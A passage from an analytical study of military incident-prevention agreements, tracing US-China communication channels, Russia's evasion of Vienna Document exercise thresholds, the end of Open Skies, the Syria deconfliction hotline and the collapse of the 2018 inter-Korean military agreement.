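On 8 March 2009, five Chinese vessels surrounded the US Navy's *Impeccable* about 120 kilometres south of Hainan, where China has a submarine base. The *Impeccable*, an unarmed ship with a largely civilian crew, tows long sonar cables to listen for submarines. The Chinese vessels came within about eight metres, stopped in its path, dropped pieces of wood into the water ahead of it and tried to hook its cables with poles. The *Impeccable*'s crew sprayed one of the boats with a fire hose.

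As in the Black Sea in 1988, neither crew had misunderstood the other. The *Impeccable* was outside China's territorial sea (12 nautical miles from the coast) but inside its exclusive economic zone (200 nautical miles), where coastal states control fishing and minerals. Washington holds that foreign warships are otherwise as free there as on the high seas, while Beijing holds that military surveys in the zone threaten its security and need its permission. Moscow and Washington settled their dispute over innocent passage with a common interpretation, but Washington and Beijing have never produced one for the economic zone. The memorandum on behaviour states that it does not prejudice either side's policy on military activities there.

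Only one of the five vessels belonged to the Chinese navy. Two were patrol ships of civilian agencies and two were trawlers. If the same encounter happened today, the 2014 rules would apply to only one of the five, the navy vessel.

The 1998 agreement was also little immediate help, because Beijing had broken off many military contacts in October 2008 over an American arms sale to Taiwan. Washington sent a destroyer to escort the *Impeccable*. The two sides held a special meeting under the agreement in August 2009, again about five months after the incident.

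### Counting risky intercepts

In October 2023 Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the Indo-Pacific, gave the first substantial public count of dangerous encounters in the air. CNN (2023) reported his total as more than 180 "coercive and risky" incidents involving American aircraft since the autumn of 2021, more than in the previous decade. That is about 90 a year, at least five times the average for that decade. The total was nearly 300 when incidents involving the aircraft of allies and partners were included, according to the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing. Ratner counted reckless manoeuvres, approaches that were too fast or too close, and the release of flares or chaff, which is metal strips that confuse radar.

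The Pentagon chose the cases and decided what counted as risky. *China's air and maritime coercion*, from the Australian think tank ASPI, notes that the Pentagon gave details of 15 incidents, about one in twelve of those it counted. The Pentagon also did not say how many intercepts were uneventful. As with the American and Soviet naval figures of the 1970s, a rise in incidents could reflect more encounters as well as worse conduct. Worse conduct is the likelier explanation, because a Beijing think tank that tracks American aircraft has put reconnaissance flights over the South China Sea at roughly a thousand a year, with no fivefold jump after 2021.

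The same thing happened less often at sea. On 3 June 2023, according to ASPI, a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American destroyer sailing through the Taiwan Strait with a Canadian ship. Both navies had adopted the Qingdao code nine years earlier. The rules of 2014 and 2015 were in force throughout the worst period on record, and neither government renounced them. This was partial compliance on the scale of erosion, and the meetings where the two sides could have discussed it had stopped.

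### August 2022 and February 2023

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2 and 3 August 2022. China regards the island as its territory and had warned her not to go. On 5 August the Chinese foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. The three military ones cancelled calls between theatre commanders (the officers who command all forces in a region), the yearly defence policy talks, and the meetings under the 1998 agreement. Some later accounts, such as UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, describe this as suspending the hotline. The list did not include the telephone link itself, though the link is of little use if officers on one side are not allowed to talk.

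The defence ministers still met in Cambodia in November 2022. At the end of January 2023, a large Chinese balloon drifted over North America. Beijing said it was a civilian weather craft that had blown off course, and Washington said it was spying. An American fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February. US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, straight after the shootdown. The Chinese ministry refused, and said some days later that the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

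The balloon resembles the stray drone in the theory of confidence-building, but in the theory the drone's owner wants the hotline. China had already explained the balloon publicly, and when the United States shot it down anyway, China saw the call as something the United States wanted and China could therefore withhold.

### Washington's explanation: silence as punishment

The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) concludes from Beijing's record of cancellations that it views military contacts as "a tool to punish or reward the United States". On this account, Beijing treats a call as a favour to Washington, to be withdrawn when Washington does something Beijing dislikes, rather than as a safety measure that serves both sides.

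Beijing cut military contacts after arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010 and after Pelosi's visit in 2022, none of which was an accident at sea or in the air. It also cancelled meetings meant to prevent accidents at a time when, by the American count, dangerous intercepts were most frequent. Unlike the price wars in the cartel model, these suspensions had no end date known in advance. According to a Pentagon account carried by the US Air Force in January 2024, China had also "consistently denied or ignored" ordinary requests for meetings at several levels.

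Washington has not always treated military contacts purely as a safety measure either. Rumsfeld restricted them after the EP-3 collision. In 2018 the Pentagon withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise because of Chinese conduct in the South China Sea. That year the United States also imposed sanctions on General Li Shangfu over arms purchases from Russia, and it kept them in place when he became defence minister in 2023. Li refused to meet Austin in Singapore that June, and Beijing cited the sanctions. In December 2020 the two sides also quarrelled over a session under the 1998 agreement. The Americans said the Chinese officers had failed to appear, and the Chinese navy replied that the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. That session lapsed over procedure rather than over a visit or arms sale.

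### Beijing's explanation: the patrols are the cause

Chinese officials attribute the incidents to American operations near China's coast. Li asked in Singapore why such incidents always took place near China and not near other countries. On this view, nobody would intercept American aircraft if they did not fly along the Chinese coast, so the safest rule would be for them to stay away. Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026) reports that after maritime talks in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese military accused the United States of using freedom of navigation as a pretext and objected to "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China".

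Chinese officials distrust rules that cover only how an encounter should go. A code for safe intercepts assumes that there will be flights to intercept, and a government that signs one may seem to have accepted them. A second objection is that such rules encourage the flights to continue, and it is often illustrated by a speeding driver whose seat belt makes him feel safe enough to keep speeding. On this view, an American commander who knows that Chinese pilots will keep their distance, and that a hotline will contain any mishap, has less reason to cancel a mission.

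Beijing's view that good communication follows from good political relations also explains the suspensions. When the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, *China, US restart key defense policy dialogues* (Jiang, 2024) reported the Chinese ministry's position that military relations should develop "on the basis of equality and respect". If a government believes the other side has just violated its sovereignty, holding routine talks about safe distances would suggest that the violation did not matter.

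### Do safety rules invite risk?

In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, which cancelled the benefit. Later research, including a 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, found that seat-belt laws saved lives, with little sign of riskier driving. Drivers may compensate somewhat, but the benefit disappears only if they compensate fully.

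The same test applies to reconnaissance flights. The yearly risk of a collision is the number of flights multiplied by the chance of a collision on each. With 1,000 flights a year and a one in 10,000 chance on each, a collision would be likely about once in ten years. If rules halved that chance, the United States would have to fly 2,000 missions a year to bring the risk back to its old level. Chinese sources have claimed that American reconnaissance flights near China rose from about 260 in 2009 to more than 1,200 in 2014. These figures are hard to verify, but if they are right, the steep increase came before the memoranda, when there were no bilateral rules to encourage it.

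A harder version of the Chinese argument applies regardless of the number of flights. Beijing has no legal power to stop the missions, but it can make them dangerous. Rules that make them safe remove that leverage and give Beijing nothing in exchange. Schelling's case for being occasionally unreasonable describes the same tactic, and Ratner, from the other side, called the intercepts an attempt to interfere with American operations. If both descriptions are right, the problem is that the Chinese government gains something from the risk, not that its pilots lack rules or training, and it will give up that gain only in return for something else.

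Events after 2023 fit this reading better than either government's account. When Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to restore military contacts, and American officials said in 2024 that the most dangerous intercepts had become much rarer. The text of the rules had not changed, and there was no sign that the United States had cut its flights by a similar amount. If close reconnaissance alone caused the danger, the danger should have continued, and the same rules had not prevented dangerous intercepts in 2022. As in Kashmir in 2021, the orders had most likely changed.

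The 1972 US-Soviet agreement was helped by each side having ships off the other's coast, a condition that is developing slowly between the United States and China. China had few forces near American territory in 2001 or 2009, so it had little to gain from rules protecting them. The Pentagon reports that in July 2024 Chinese and Russian bombers flew together for the first time into the zone off Alaska where the United States asks approaching aircraft to identify themselves. As Chinese crews fly and sail further from home, Beijing should gain more from such rules, though it may still put more value on the freedom to harass others near its own coast.

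### Ten months to restore what one day had cut

The channels came back one at a time, from December 2023 to October 2024.

| Channel | Before | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between the top military officers | None since 2022 | Video call, 21 December 2023 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled August 2022 | Washington, January 2024 |
| Working group under the 1998 agreement | Cancelled August 2022 | April 2024 |
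| Defence ministers | Call refused February 2023 | Video call in April 2024, meeting in May |
| Theatre commanders | Cancelled August 2022 | Video call over the telephone link, September 2024 |
| Crisis communications working group | No meeting since October 2020 | October 2024 |

The two presidents agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks. In *US-China high-level military dialogues gather pace; new crisis meeting on horizon*, Liu described the talks as gathering pace by July 2024, but the commanders of opposing forces did not speak until ten months after the presidents' agreement. A leader who suspends a channel, intending to reopen it after a quarrel, should expect a similar delay. The two defence ministries also set up a group in June 2024 to agree on the meaning of key terms, a sign that they could take little for granted after such a gap.

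Late in 2024 the Chinese military again refused contact, turning down a meeting with Austin and not taking a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior American officer. Beijing had also halted separate talks on nuclear arms control that July because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Those talks had opened in November 2023 and were the first in nearly five years, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

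But in November 2024, the same month the Chinese military turned Austin down, its officers held both a working group and the annual session under the 1998 agreement. They have kept to this timetable since. The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reported meetings in April 2025, at the height of a tariff war, and in November 2025, when the two sides reviewed typical encounters so that front-line crews could learn from them. Further rounds in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai that November brought the total to six in less than three years. Beijing appears to have separated the working-level safety talks from the high-level meetings it uses to show displeasure, roughly as the American and Soviet navies did after the invasion of Afghanistan. No visit like Pelosi's has yet tested this separation.

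### The unfinished memorandum

Pete Hegseth, Austin's successor, and Dong Jun, the Chinese defence minister, agreed on new communication channels at the end of October 2025, on the margins of a regional meeting in Malaysia. The Watch quotes Hegseth as saying that the channels should "deconflict and de-escalate any problems that arise". He did not explain how they would differ from the telephone link of 2008 or the crisis annex of 2015. At defence policy talks in December 2025, the Pentagon again called for a wider range of contacts.

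On 26 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the two sides would finish preparing a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported this as an agreement to sign one. The one-page Chinese statement gave few details. The two governments also agreed on an AI incident channel that month.

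Officials from both militaries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 as the Crisis Communications and Prevention Working Group. Reports disagree on whether this was the group's first meeting or its fourth. Official statements settle the question in favour of the fourth:

- The first took place by video on 28 and 29 October 2020. Lokmat Times' *US, China launch first crisis communications working group* (2020) quotes the US Defense Department's release, which calls it the first. The Chinese ministry confirmed the video conference, as Zhang (2020), in *China, US militaries to enhance dialogue, manage differences*, reported, but described it as a discussion of risk management.
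- The second took place in October 2024, and the Pentagon's 2025 report numbers it so.
- On 13 November 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman called the Washington meeting the fourth, in a statement published by Global Times (2026).

A third meeting must have taken place between October 2024 and November 2026, although neither government's statement on the Washington meeting gives a date for it. The claim of a "first" meeting seems to come from a misreading. UA.News uses the phrase in its opening, but later explains that this was the first meeting since the September announcement. The group has also changed its name since 2020, which may have added to the confusion. The American statement, which Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) relays, calls the group "annual", but it has met only four times in six years, with a four-year gap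 after the first meeting.

The November meeting produced no text, but the two sides agreed that practical communication measures were important and discussed additional channels. Two weeks later the *South China Morning Post* reported that the memorandum was moving slowly. *防台海擦槍走火？*, a summary of the report on the Taiwanese news site UDN, cited unnamed sources who said that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department differed over the memorandum's scope. One source said that Beijing seemed to want to conclude it, while American officials disagreed about how far to take cooperation. If that is accurate, the two sides have switched roles, since for most of the previous two decades Washington had asked for channels and Beijing had held back. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described the memorandum as unfinished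 on 3 December.

The existing channels suit small incidents. A Chinese analyst quoted in the same report said that the maritime talks can deal with a close pass between two aircraft but not with a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons, and that the officials in the working groups are too junior. A Pentagon office director and a Chinese senior colonel led the November meeting, and neither could have ordered forces to stand down. The commanders who could do so have started to meet again. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, spoke in 2024 to the Chinese commander responsible for the South China Sea. He met General Yang Zhibin, whose command covers the Taiwan Strait, in Canada in the late summer of 2026.

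## Agreements suspended step by step in Europe and Korea, 2014–2026

India and China left their border agreements in force even after Galwan, and Beijing cut its talks with the Pentagon but kept the rules of behaviour. Governments in Europe and Korea instead suspended agreements a piece at a time, usually presenting each step as a measured reply to the other side's actions. By 2024 Russia had stopped sharing military data with its neighbours, American and Russian observation flights had ended, and the two Koreas had undone nearly all of their detailed 2018 agreement.

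### Exercises sized to fit the rules

The Vienna Document, which the OSCE states last reissued in 2011, still uses the thresholds set in 1992. States must give notice of exercises with at least 9,000 troops and invite observers to those with at least 13,000. These thresholds count only troops exercising under a single operational command. An army could therefore exercise 48,000 troops at once without giving notice by splitting them into six drills of 8,000, each under its own commander.

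Snap exercises, which are readiness tests that begin without warning to the units involved, are another way around the rules. The Vienna Document waives its 42-day notice for them, although a state should still report a large one when the troops set out. NATO (2017) cites Valery Gerasimov, Russia's chief of the general staff, as giving a total of 24 large snap exercises. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. Russia held one on that scale in February 2014, while its soldiers were taking control of Crimea.

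According to Rosa-Hernández (2023), in *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*, Moscow argues that a surprise test loses its value if other countries know about it in advance. This is a reasonable argument for a test involving a brigade, but a weaker one for 150,000 troops near a border, because neighbours cannot tell such a test from an attack until it is over.

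The best documented case of splitting is *Zapad-2017*, which Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September 2017. They announced 12,700 troops, 10,200 of them in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. Belarus notified the other OSCE states on 2 August, just inside the deadline, according to Belarus.by's *Some 10,200 military personnel to participate in Zapad 2017 in Belarus* (2017). Russia sent no notice because its own share was below the notification threshold of 9,000. RUSI's *Zapad-2017* (2017) noted that even the combined total was 300 short of the 13,000 at which observers become compulsory.

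Western governments estimated far more troops than the announced figure, but their estimates varied. NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, spoke of 100,000 before the exercise, and the NATO article later gave 60,000 to 70,000. Giles (2018), in *Russia Hit Multiple Targets with Zapad-2017*, found no visible evidence for 100,000 and cited two independent estimates of 45,000 and 48,000. Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*, reported that Russia's ambassador to NATO, Alexander Grushko, objected to the alliance's way of counting. Giles partly agrees with him, because analysts had to guess which drills across Russia belonged to *Zapad*, and the same method would merge many unrelated NATO exercises into one. But even the lower independent estimate is more than three times the announced figure.

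The announced totals give stronger evidence of evasion than any estimate, because they do not depend on Western counting.

| Exercise | Part of Russia | Troops announced | Estimate in the NATO article |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Zapad* 2009 | West | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| *Vostok* 2010 | East | 20,000 | – |
| *Tsentr* 2011 | Centre | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| *Kavkaz* 2012 | South | 8,000 | – |
| *Zapad* 2013 | West | 11,920 | 90,000 |
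| *Vostok* 2014 | East | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| *Tsentr* 2015 | Centre | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| *Kavkaz* 2016 | South | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| *Zapad* 2017 | West | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

The five western and southern exercises fell within the Vienna Document's area. Official figures put all of them below the 13,000-troop threshold, four by no more than 1,100. Moscow announced much larger numbers in the centre and east, where by NATO's account the document's duties did not apply. This pattern would be unlikely if planners had ignored the threshold.

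Belarus, by contrast, briefed Western governments before the same exercise and invited observers it was not obliged to invite. Giles judged that the opportunities to watch the Belarusian part were better than ever before. The two armies were training together under the same document, so the evasion was Russia's choice.

*Undermining a measure of confidence* (Hughes 2021) examines NATO's reactions to Soviet and Russian exercises from 1980 to 2017. It finds that perceived breaches of the notification rules worried the alliance more than the size or content of the exercises did. Breaches thus served as a warning, as NATO had hoped in 1983, but they raised too many false alarms. Poland, Lithuania and Ukraine feared that *Zapad-2017* was cover for an attack, but none followed. By 2022, Russia's neighbours could infer little from an unreported exercise alone.

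### An update that Russia would not discuss

The OSCE states had agreed to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years, so a new version was due in 2016. NATO members wanted it to cover the kinds of exercise Russia was not reporting. That February, Russia's deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said further duties were "senseless" when NATO was training against Russia and cutting military contacts, according to TASS's *Moscow sees no sense in modernising arms control deal* (2016). Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov gave the same reason in Bratislava in December 2019, and another Russian diplomat rejected even a technical reissue, according to TASS's *Russia rejects proposals to modernize Vienna Document*.

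Russia had earlier accepted some transparency measures. In 2007 it suspended the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. When NATO states later stopped sending it data under the treaty, the Russian Foreign Ministry (2011) replied that the Vienna Document and the Open Skies flights gave "necessary and sufficient transparency". After 2014, Moscow wanted an end to NATO's deployments near its borders in return for openness. PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, argued that NATO wanted to update the Vienna Document only to see more of Russia's military activity, and that a separate agreement on the update was therefore inappropriate.

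NATO governments would not give up deployments in exchange for notifications, because they saw the deployments as a response to the seizure of Crimea. The stalemate benefited the side that was using gaps in the existing rules. In a statement published by the OSCE, one delegation said Russia's obstruction was impossible to justify but conceded that Russia was not the only state to have applied its commitments selectively.

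### Open Skies: limits answered with limits

The Open Skies Treaty, in force since 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over one another's territory at short notice. Any member could obtain the pictures. Two disputes over where the aircraft could fly did the most to weaken the treaty.

In 2014 Russia limited Open Skies Treaty observation flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres. It complained that a long Polish flight had disrupted civil air traffic there. Washington called the limit a violation because the treaty set no such limit for Kaliningrad.

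The other dispute concerned Georgia. The treaty keeps observation aircraft ten kilometres away from the border of a non-member state. Russia recognises Georgia's breakaway regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as states, so it closed a ten-kilometre strip beside them to observation flights. Georgia could not accept this without appearing to recognise them too, and it refused Russian flights over its own territory. A Russian diplomat, quoted by TASS, called Georgia's reasons "trumped up". Because of the dispute, the members could not agree on a schedule, and regular flights stopped throughout 2018.

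From that year the United States limited Russian flights over Hawaii and withdrew permission for overnight stops at two air bases. It described these steps as a response that it would reverse if Russia lifted its own restrictions. In September 2019 Russia refused part of an American and Canadian flight over a large exercise. Early in 2020 Russia allowed a flight over Kaliningrad to go beyond the usual limit.

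Each side answered limits on flights with limits of its own, the kind of reciprocity that the models in an earlier section support, and this kept the treaty alive for several years. The Trump administration announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave anyway, citing Russian violations, and it left that November. Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass pictures of its territory to the United States. They gave no guarantee that satisfied Russia, and it left in December 2021.

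### Russia ends the data exchange

Russia's compliance with the Vienna Document shrank in stages. In 2014 armed men kept OSCE military teams out of Crimea. In February 2021 the Russian defence ministry refused to take part in an OSCE military seminar because of exercises and reconnaissance flights near Russia's border (The Moscow Times, 2021). That spring Ukraine used the document's procedure for unusual military activity to ask why Russian forces were gathering nearby. Moscow said it did not have to answer, but let Swiss inspectors into two border regions.

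In January 2022 Russian troops moved into Belarus for another exercise, and Latvia asked to inspect. Russia refused, citing Covid-19, and then stopped receiving inspectors altogether. The Latvian defence ministry noted that the pandemic had not prevented Russia from massing troops. Unreported exercises were not unusual, but refusing all inspections was, and the refusal came a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. Rosa-Hernández argues that the Vienna Document did little to prevent the war but helped Ukraine and NATO governments draw public attention to the build-up.

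The annual exchange of military data was the last to stop. On 16 January 2023, Russia's chief delegate in Vienna, Konstantin Gavrilov, wrote that Russia would not supply the year's figures on its forces. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023) confirms the date, and Rosa-Hernández's *Russia Refuses Annual Vienna Document Data Exchange* (2023) quotes his reasons. The Czech Republic had suspended its duties towards Russia, and Ukraine had said it would not join the exchange. Gavrilov argued that if Russia supplied its data to anyone, those two countries would get it. He also accused 29 states of sending notices late.

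Fifty of the 57 participating states supplied their data on time, and Ukraine supplied its data late, despite its earlier statement. The other complaint is harder to dismiss, because late notices are a common minor breach and the State Department, in its reply, claimed full compliance only for the United States. In March, Gavrilov added that Russia had learned of a large French-led exercise from the press.

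A data exchange among many states is hard to suspend towards only one of them. The Czech Republic withheld its cooperation from Russia alone, and Russia withheld its figures from everyone. NATO governments faced the same difficulty when Russia left the CFE treaty completely on 7 November 2023. They suspended the treaty the same day, although they could have kept it going among themselves. According to reports cited by Zagorski (2024) in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE*, they did so partly because Belarus, which was still in the treaty, could have passed their data to Moscow.

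NATO and Russia agree on most of these events but disagree about where the story begins. NATO starts with Russia's use of exercises before its attacks on Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, followed by Russia's evasion of rules that would have made the alliance's estimates unnecessary. Russia starts in the 1990s. Yulia Zhdanova, Gavrilov's successor, argues in TASS's *Russian diplomat blames West for erosion of conventional arms control in Europe* that the West valued limits on tanks while Moscow had most of them. She says the West never ratified an updated treaty after the Russian withdrawals and now uses the Vienna Document for "information war". NATO states did decline to ratify the update, saying that Russian troops remained in Georgia and Moldova. Russia's grievance may explain why it lost interest in arms control, but it does little to explain why Russia kept announcing exercises of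 just under 13,000 troops.

Russia never withdrew from the Vienna Document, and Belarus resumed inspections in 2022, but the document no longer provides reliable troop numbers. For *Zapad-2025*, Belarus first planned more than 13,000 troops and said it would not invite observers from Poland, Latvia and Estonia because they had not hosted its own, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia and Belarus Decrease Parameters of Zapad 2025 Joint Military Exercise*. Belarus then cut the exercise and reported 7,000 troops on its territory. AFP's *Putin says 100,000 troops take part in Belarus-Russia drills* (2025) gives Vladimir Putin's figure for the whole exercise, while Lithuania's intelligence service, VSD, estimated 30,000 at most. Moscow had an interest in a low figure in 2017, but by 2025, with much of its army in Ukraine, it probably wanted a high one.

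In June 2026 the OSCE's secretary general, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, proposed replacing the fixed exchange of past data with a continuously shared picture of military activity, according to Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026). The member states are far from negotiating that. When their ministers met on 3 December 2026, they had not yet agreed who would chair the organisation in 2027, according to ABC Color's *La OSCE abre su consejo ministerial con dudas* (2026). Russia was blocking candidates from NATO countries, and neither Lavrov nor the US Secretary of State attended.

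### A telephone line in Syria

While these agreements were failing, American and Russian officers spoke by telephone every day. In September 2015 Russia began bombing in Syria, where an American-led coalition was already carrying out air strikes against the Islamic State group. In October the two militaries signed an unpublished memorandum on flight safety. It set rules for pilots and opened a telephone line between the American air operations centre in Qatar and Russia's air base on the Syrian coast. Officers used the line to tell each other where their aircraft would be. The Pentagon insisted that the arrangement involved no intelligence sharing or agreement on targets.

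Zagorski classes the Syrian line as risk reduction, which he distinguishes from confidence-building because it only keeps communication open so that officers can settle incidents quickly. The line did not require either side to reveal the size or purpose of its forces.

The line survived several serious quarrels. In April 2017 the United States used it to warn Russia before firing cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after a chemical attack. Russia then announced that it was suspending the memorandum, and made a similar announcement in June, when an American fighter shot down a Syrian one. The next day the most senior American officer, General Joseph Dunford, said that the two operations centres were still in contact. Anthony notes that they were using the channel in April 2018, when tension over chemical weapons was high again.

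In February 2018, several hundred fighters, including Russian mercenaries, attacked a post in eastern Syria that housed American soldiers. American officers called their Russian counterparts, who said the attackers were not theirs. American aircraft and artillery then killed many of the attackers. The call did not prevent the deaths, but both governments could avoid treating the fight as a battle between their armies.

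Violations continued, and each side accused the other of flying without coordination or too close. In July 2023, four months after a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea, Russian pilots dropped flares on American drones over Syria and damaged one. Officers kept calling each other because losing contact would have endangered both air forces within hours, whereas a government that withholds a yearly report on its tank numbers suffers no immediate loss. Publicly suspending an agreement also did Moscow little harm as long as the hotline still worked.

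Syria is an easier case than Europe, because neither power was defending its own border there and neither wanted to fight the other. The hotline would probably have been less useful if one of them had wanted to fight.

### What the two Koreas agreed in 2018

The defence ministers of North and South Korea signed the Comprehensive Military Agreement on 19 September 2018, at a summit in Pyongyang between Kim Jong Un and South Korean President Moon Jae-in. Most of its obligations applied near the Military Demarcation Line, which has divided the two armies since the 1953 armistice. The line runs down the middle of the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip about four kilometres wide.

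| Subject | What both sides promised | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Air | No aeroplanes within 40 km of the line in the east or 20 km in the west. Limits of 10 km for helicopters, 15 km (east) or 10 km (west) for drones, and 25 km for balloons | South Korea suspended it in November 2023 |
| Sea | No live fire or naval exercises in zones off both coasts, about 135 km long in the west and 80 km in the east. Covers on coastal guns and closed gunports | North Korea shelled the zones in 2022 and January 2024 |
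| Land | No artillery practice, and no field exercises by a regiment or more, within 5 km of the line | South Korea stopped observing it in 2024 |
| Guard posts | Each side removes 11 posts that stand within 1 km of the other's | North Korea rebuilt its posts from November 2023 |
| Panmunjom | Guards at the meeting point carry no weapons | North Korean guards rearmed in late 2023 |
| Warnings | Five steps on land and at sea, and four in the air, before using force | South Korea suspended them with the rest in June 2024 |
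| Joint committee | Regular talks on large exercises, reconnaissance and other disputes | It never met |

The 2018 inter-Korean military agreement was more detailed than anything India and China had signed, setting distances in kilometres for each type of aircraft. Both sides quickly carried out the visible parts and inspected each other's demolished guard posts in December 2018. But they never set up the planned committee, which was meant to do what the annual review does for the American and Russian navies.

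### From stray shots to full suspension

North Korea fired coastal guns inside the western sea zone in November 2019. In May 2020 its soldiers hit a South Korean guard post with several rounds, and the South Koreans fired back about half an hour later. The South's military thought the first shots were probably accidental. The American-led United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice, could not determine whether they were, but found that both sides had violated it.

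The number of violations here also depended on what was counted. South Korea's defence ministry listed 17 clear violations by the end of 2022, most of them from that year, when the North fired hundreds of shells into the sea zones. In late 2023 it gave a total of about 3,600, mainly because it now included each time the North had opened a coastal gunport. By the first count, the agreement appears to have held for three years before the North began breaking it repeatedly, while by the second the North appears never to have taken it seriously.

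The final sequence began with drones.

1. On 26 December 2022 five North Korean drones crossed the line, and one approached the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea failed to shoot any down and sent its own drones north. The UN Command again found both sides in breach of the armistice. President Yoon Suk Yeol told officials to consider suspending the 2018 agreement if the North intruded again.
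2. In April 2023 North Korea stopped answering the daily calls on the military and liaison lines.
3. On 21 November 2023 it put a reconnaissance satellite into orbit. South Korea suspended the no-fly clause the next day and resumed surveillance flights near the line.
4. On 23 November North Korea declared that the agreement no longer bound it at all. Its soldiers began rebuilding guard posts within days.
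5. On 5 January 2024 it fired about 200 shells near South Korean islands in the west. The South fired back into the same waters and then announced that it no longer recognised the land and sea zones.
6. In late May North Korea began sending balloons loaded with rubbish across the border. It was answering South Korean activists who floated propaganda leaflets north, and whom Seoul could no longer easily stop because its constitutional court had struck down a ban in 2023.
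7. On 4 June 2024 South Korea suspended the whole agreement "until mutual trust is restored", and loudspeakers began broadcasting to the North again a few days later.

### How a partial suspension became a total one

In November 2023, South Korea suspended one clause of its 2018 military agreement with North Korea and left the rest in force. It described the step as limited, but North Korea responded by abandoning the whole agreement.

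North Korea's satellite launch breached UN Security Council resolutions but not the 2018 agreement, which doesn't cover satellites or missiles. Seoul had a serious military argument that it should not have to keep its surveillance aircraft back while the North was gaining a view from orbit. But tit-for-tat works only if both sides agree on what the last move was. The South saw itself as responding to a long run of violations, while the North could claim that the South had been the first to openly breach the text.

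The no-fly zones were also worth more to North Korea, because they mostly restrained South Korea and its American ally, which have much better surveillance aircraft. Suppose, for illustration, that the zones were worth 5 points to North Korea and that its own duties on guns, guard posts and exercises were a burden of 3. Staying in the agreement left it 2 points better off. Without the zones, staying would leave it 3 points worse off, so it would do better to abandon the whole agreement. Suspending one clause out of seven looks like a proportionate penalty to Seoul, but it can remove the other side's whole reason for complying.

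The two governments had no procedure for correcting either misreading. The joint committee that was meant to discuss reconnaissance, among other subjects, had never met, and the telephone lines had been silent for seven months. Unlike the firms in Green and Porter's cartel model, Seoul set no end date for its suspension. It made resumption depend on "mutual trust", which either government can say is lacking for as long as it likes.

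There is a good argument that the satellite launch and the suspension were only occasions for ending an agreement that both governments already wanted to be rid of. North Korea had shelled the sea zones in 2022 and cut the hotlines in 2023. In October 2023, a month before the launch, South Korea's defence minister, Shin Won-sik, called for suspending the no-fly clause. At the end of the year Kim abandoned the goal of reunification and began describing the South as a hostile foreign state.

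The guard posts are evidence against the strongest form of that argument. North Korea left them demolished for five years, through the barrages of 2022 and the dispute over drones, and rebuilt them only after the South's suspension. The clauses still being observed in November 2023 might have lasted for some time, but keeping them was unlikely to restore the rest, given the direction of Kim's policy.

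### Attempts at repair since 2025

Lee Jae Myung, who became South Korea's president in June 2025, switched off the loudspeakers in his first weeks, and North Korea stopped its own broadcasts soon afterwards, according to Mediafax's *Coreea de Sud cere discuții militare cu Phenianul*. The step was easy to take, and the other side could hear it at once and copy it the same night. That August, Lee promised to restore the 2018 agreement in stages. By its eighth anniversary in September 2026, his government was still reviewing a partial restoration, including the no-fly zones, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026). Former president Moon urged on the anniversary that the military telephone lines be restored first. He also said the rules needed to cover drones, cyberattacks and electronic warfare, which had grown since 2018.

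The suspension also affected ecological and historical projects that South Korea had run in the DMZ since 2020. The UN Command, which controls entry, has refused access since May 2024 and now gives the invalidation of the 2018 agreement as a reason, according to The Korea Times' *Key gov't-led DMZ projects remain stalled as UNC denies clearance* (2026). Seoul can reverse its own suspension by a cabinet decision, but other bodies have since adjusted their rules to it.

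The demarcation line has also become harder to find. Since April 2024 North Korean soldiers have been clearing ground, building barriers and laying mines beside it. According to South Korean accounts, this work causes most of the friction. The armistice commission put up 1,292 markers in the 1950s, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul proposes talks with Pyongyang over disputed MDL, but response unlikely* reports that many have probably disappeared. The two armies and the UN Command now disagree about where parts of the line run, much as India and China do in the Himalayas. South Korean troops have fired dozens of warning shots at work parties that may have believed they were on their own side.

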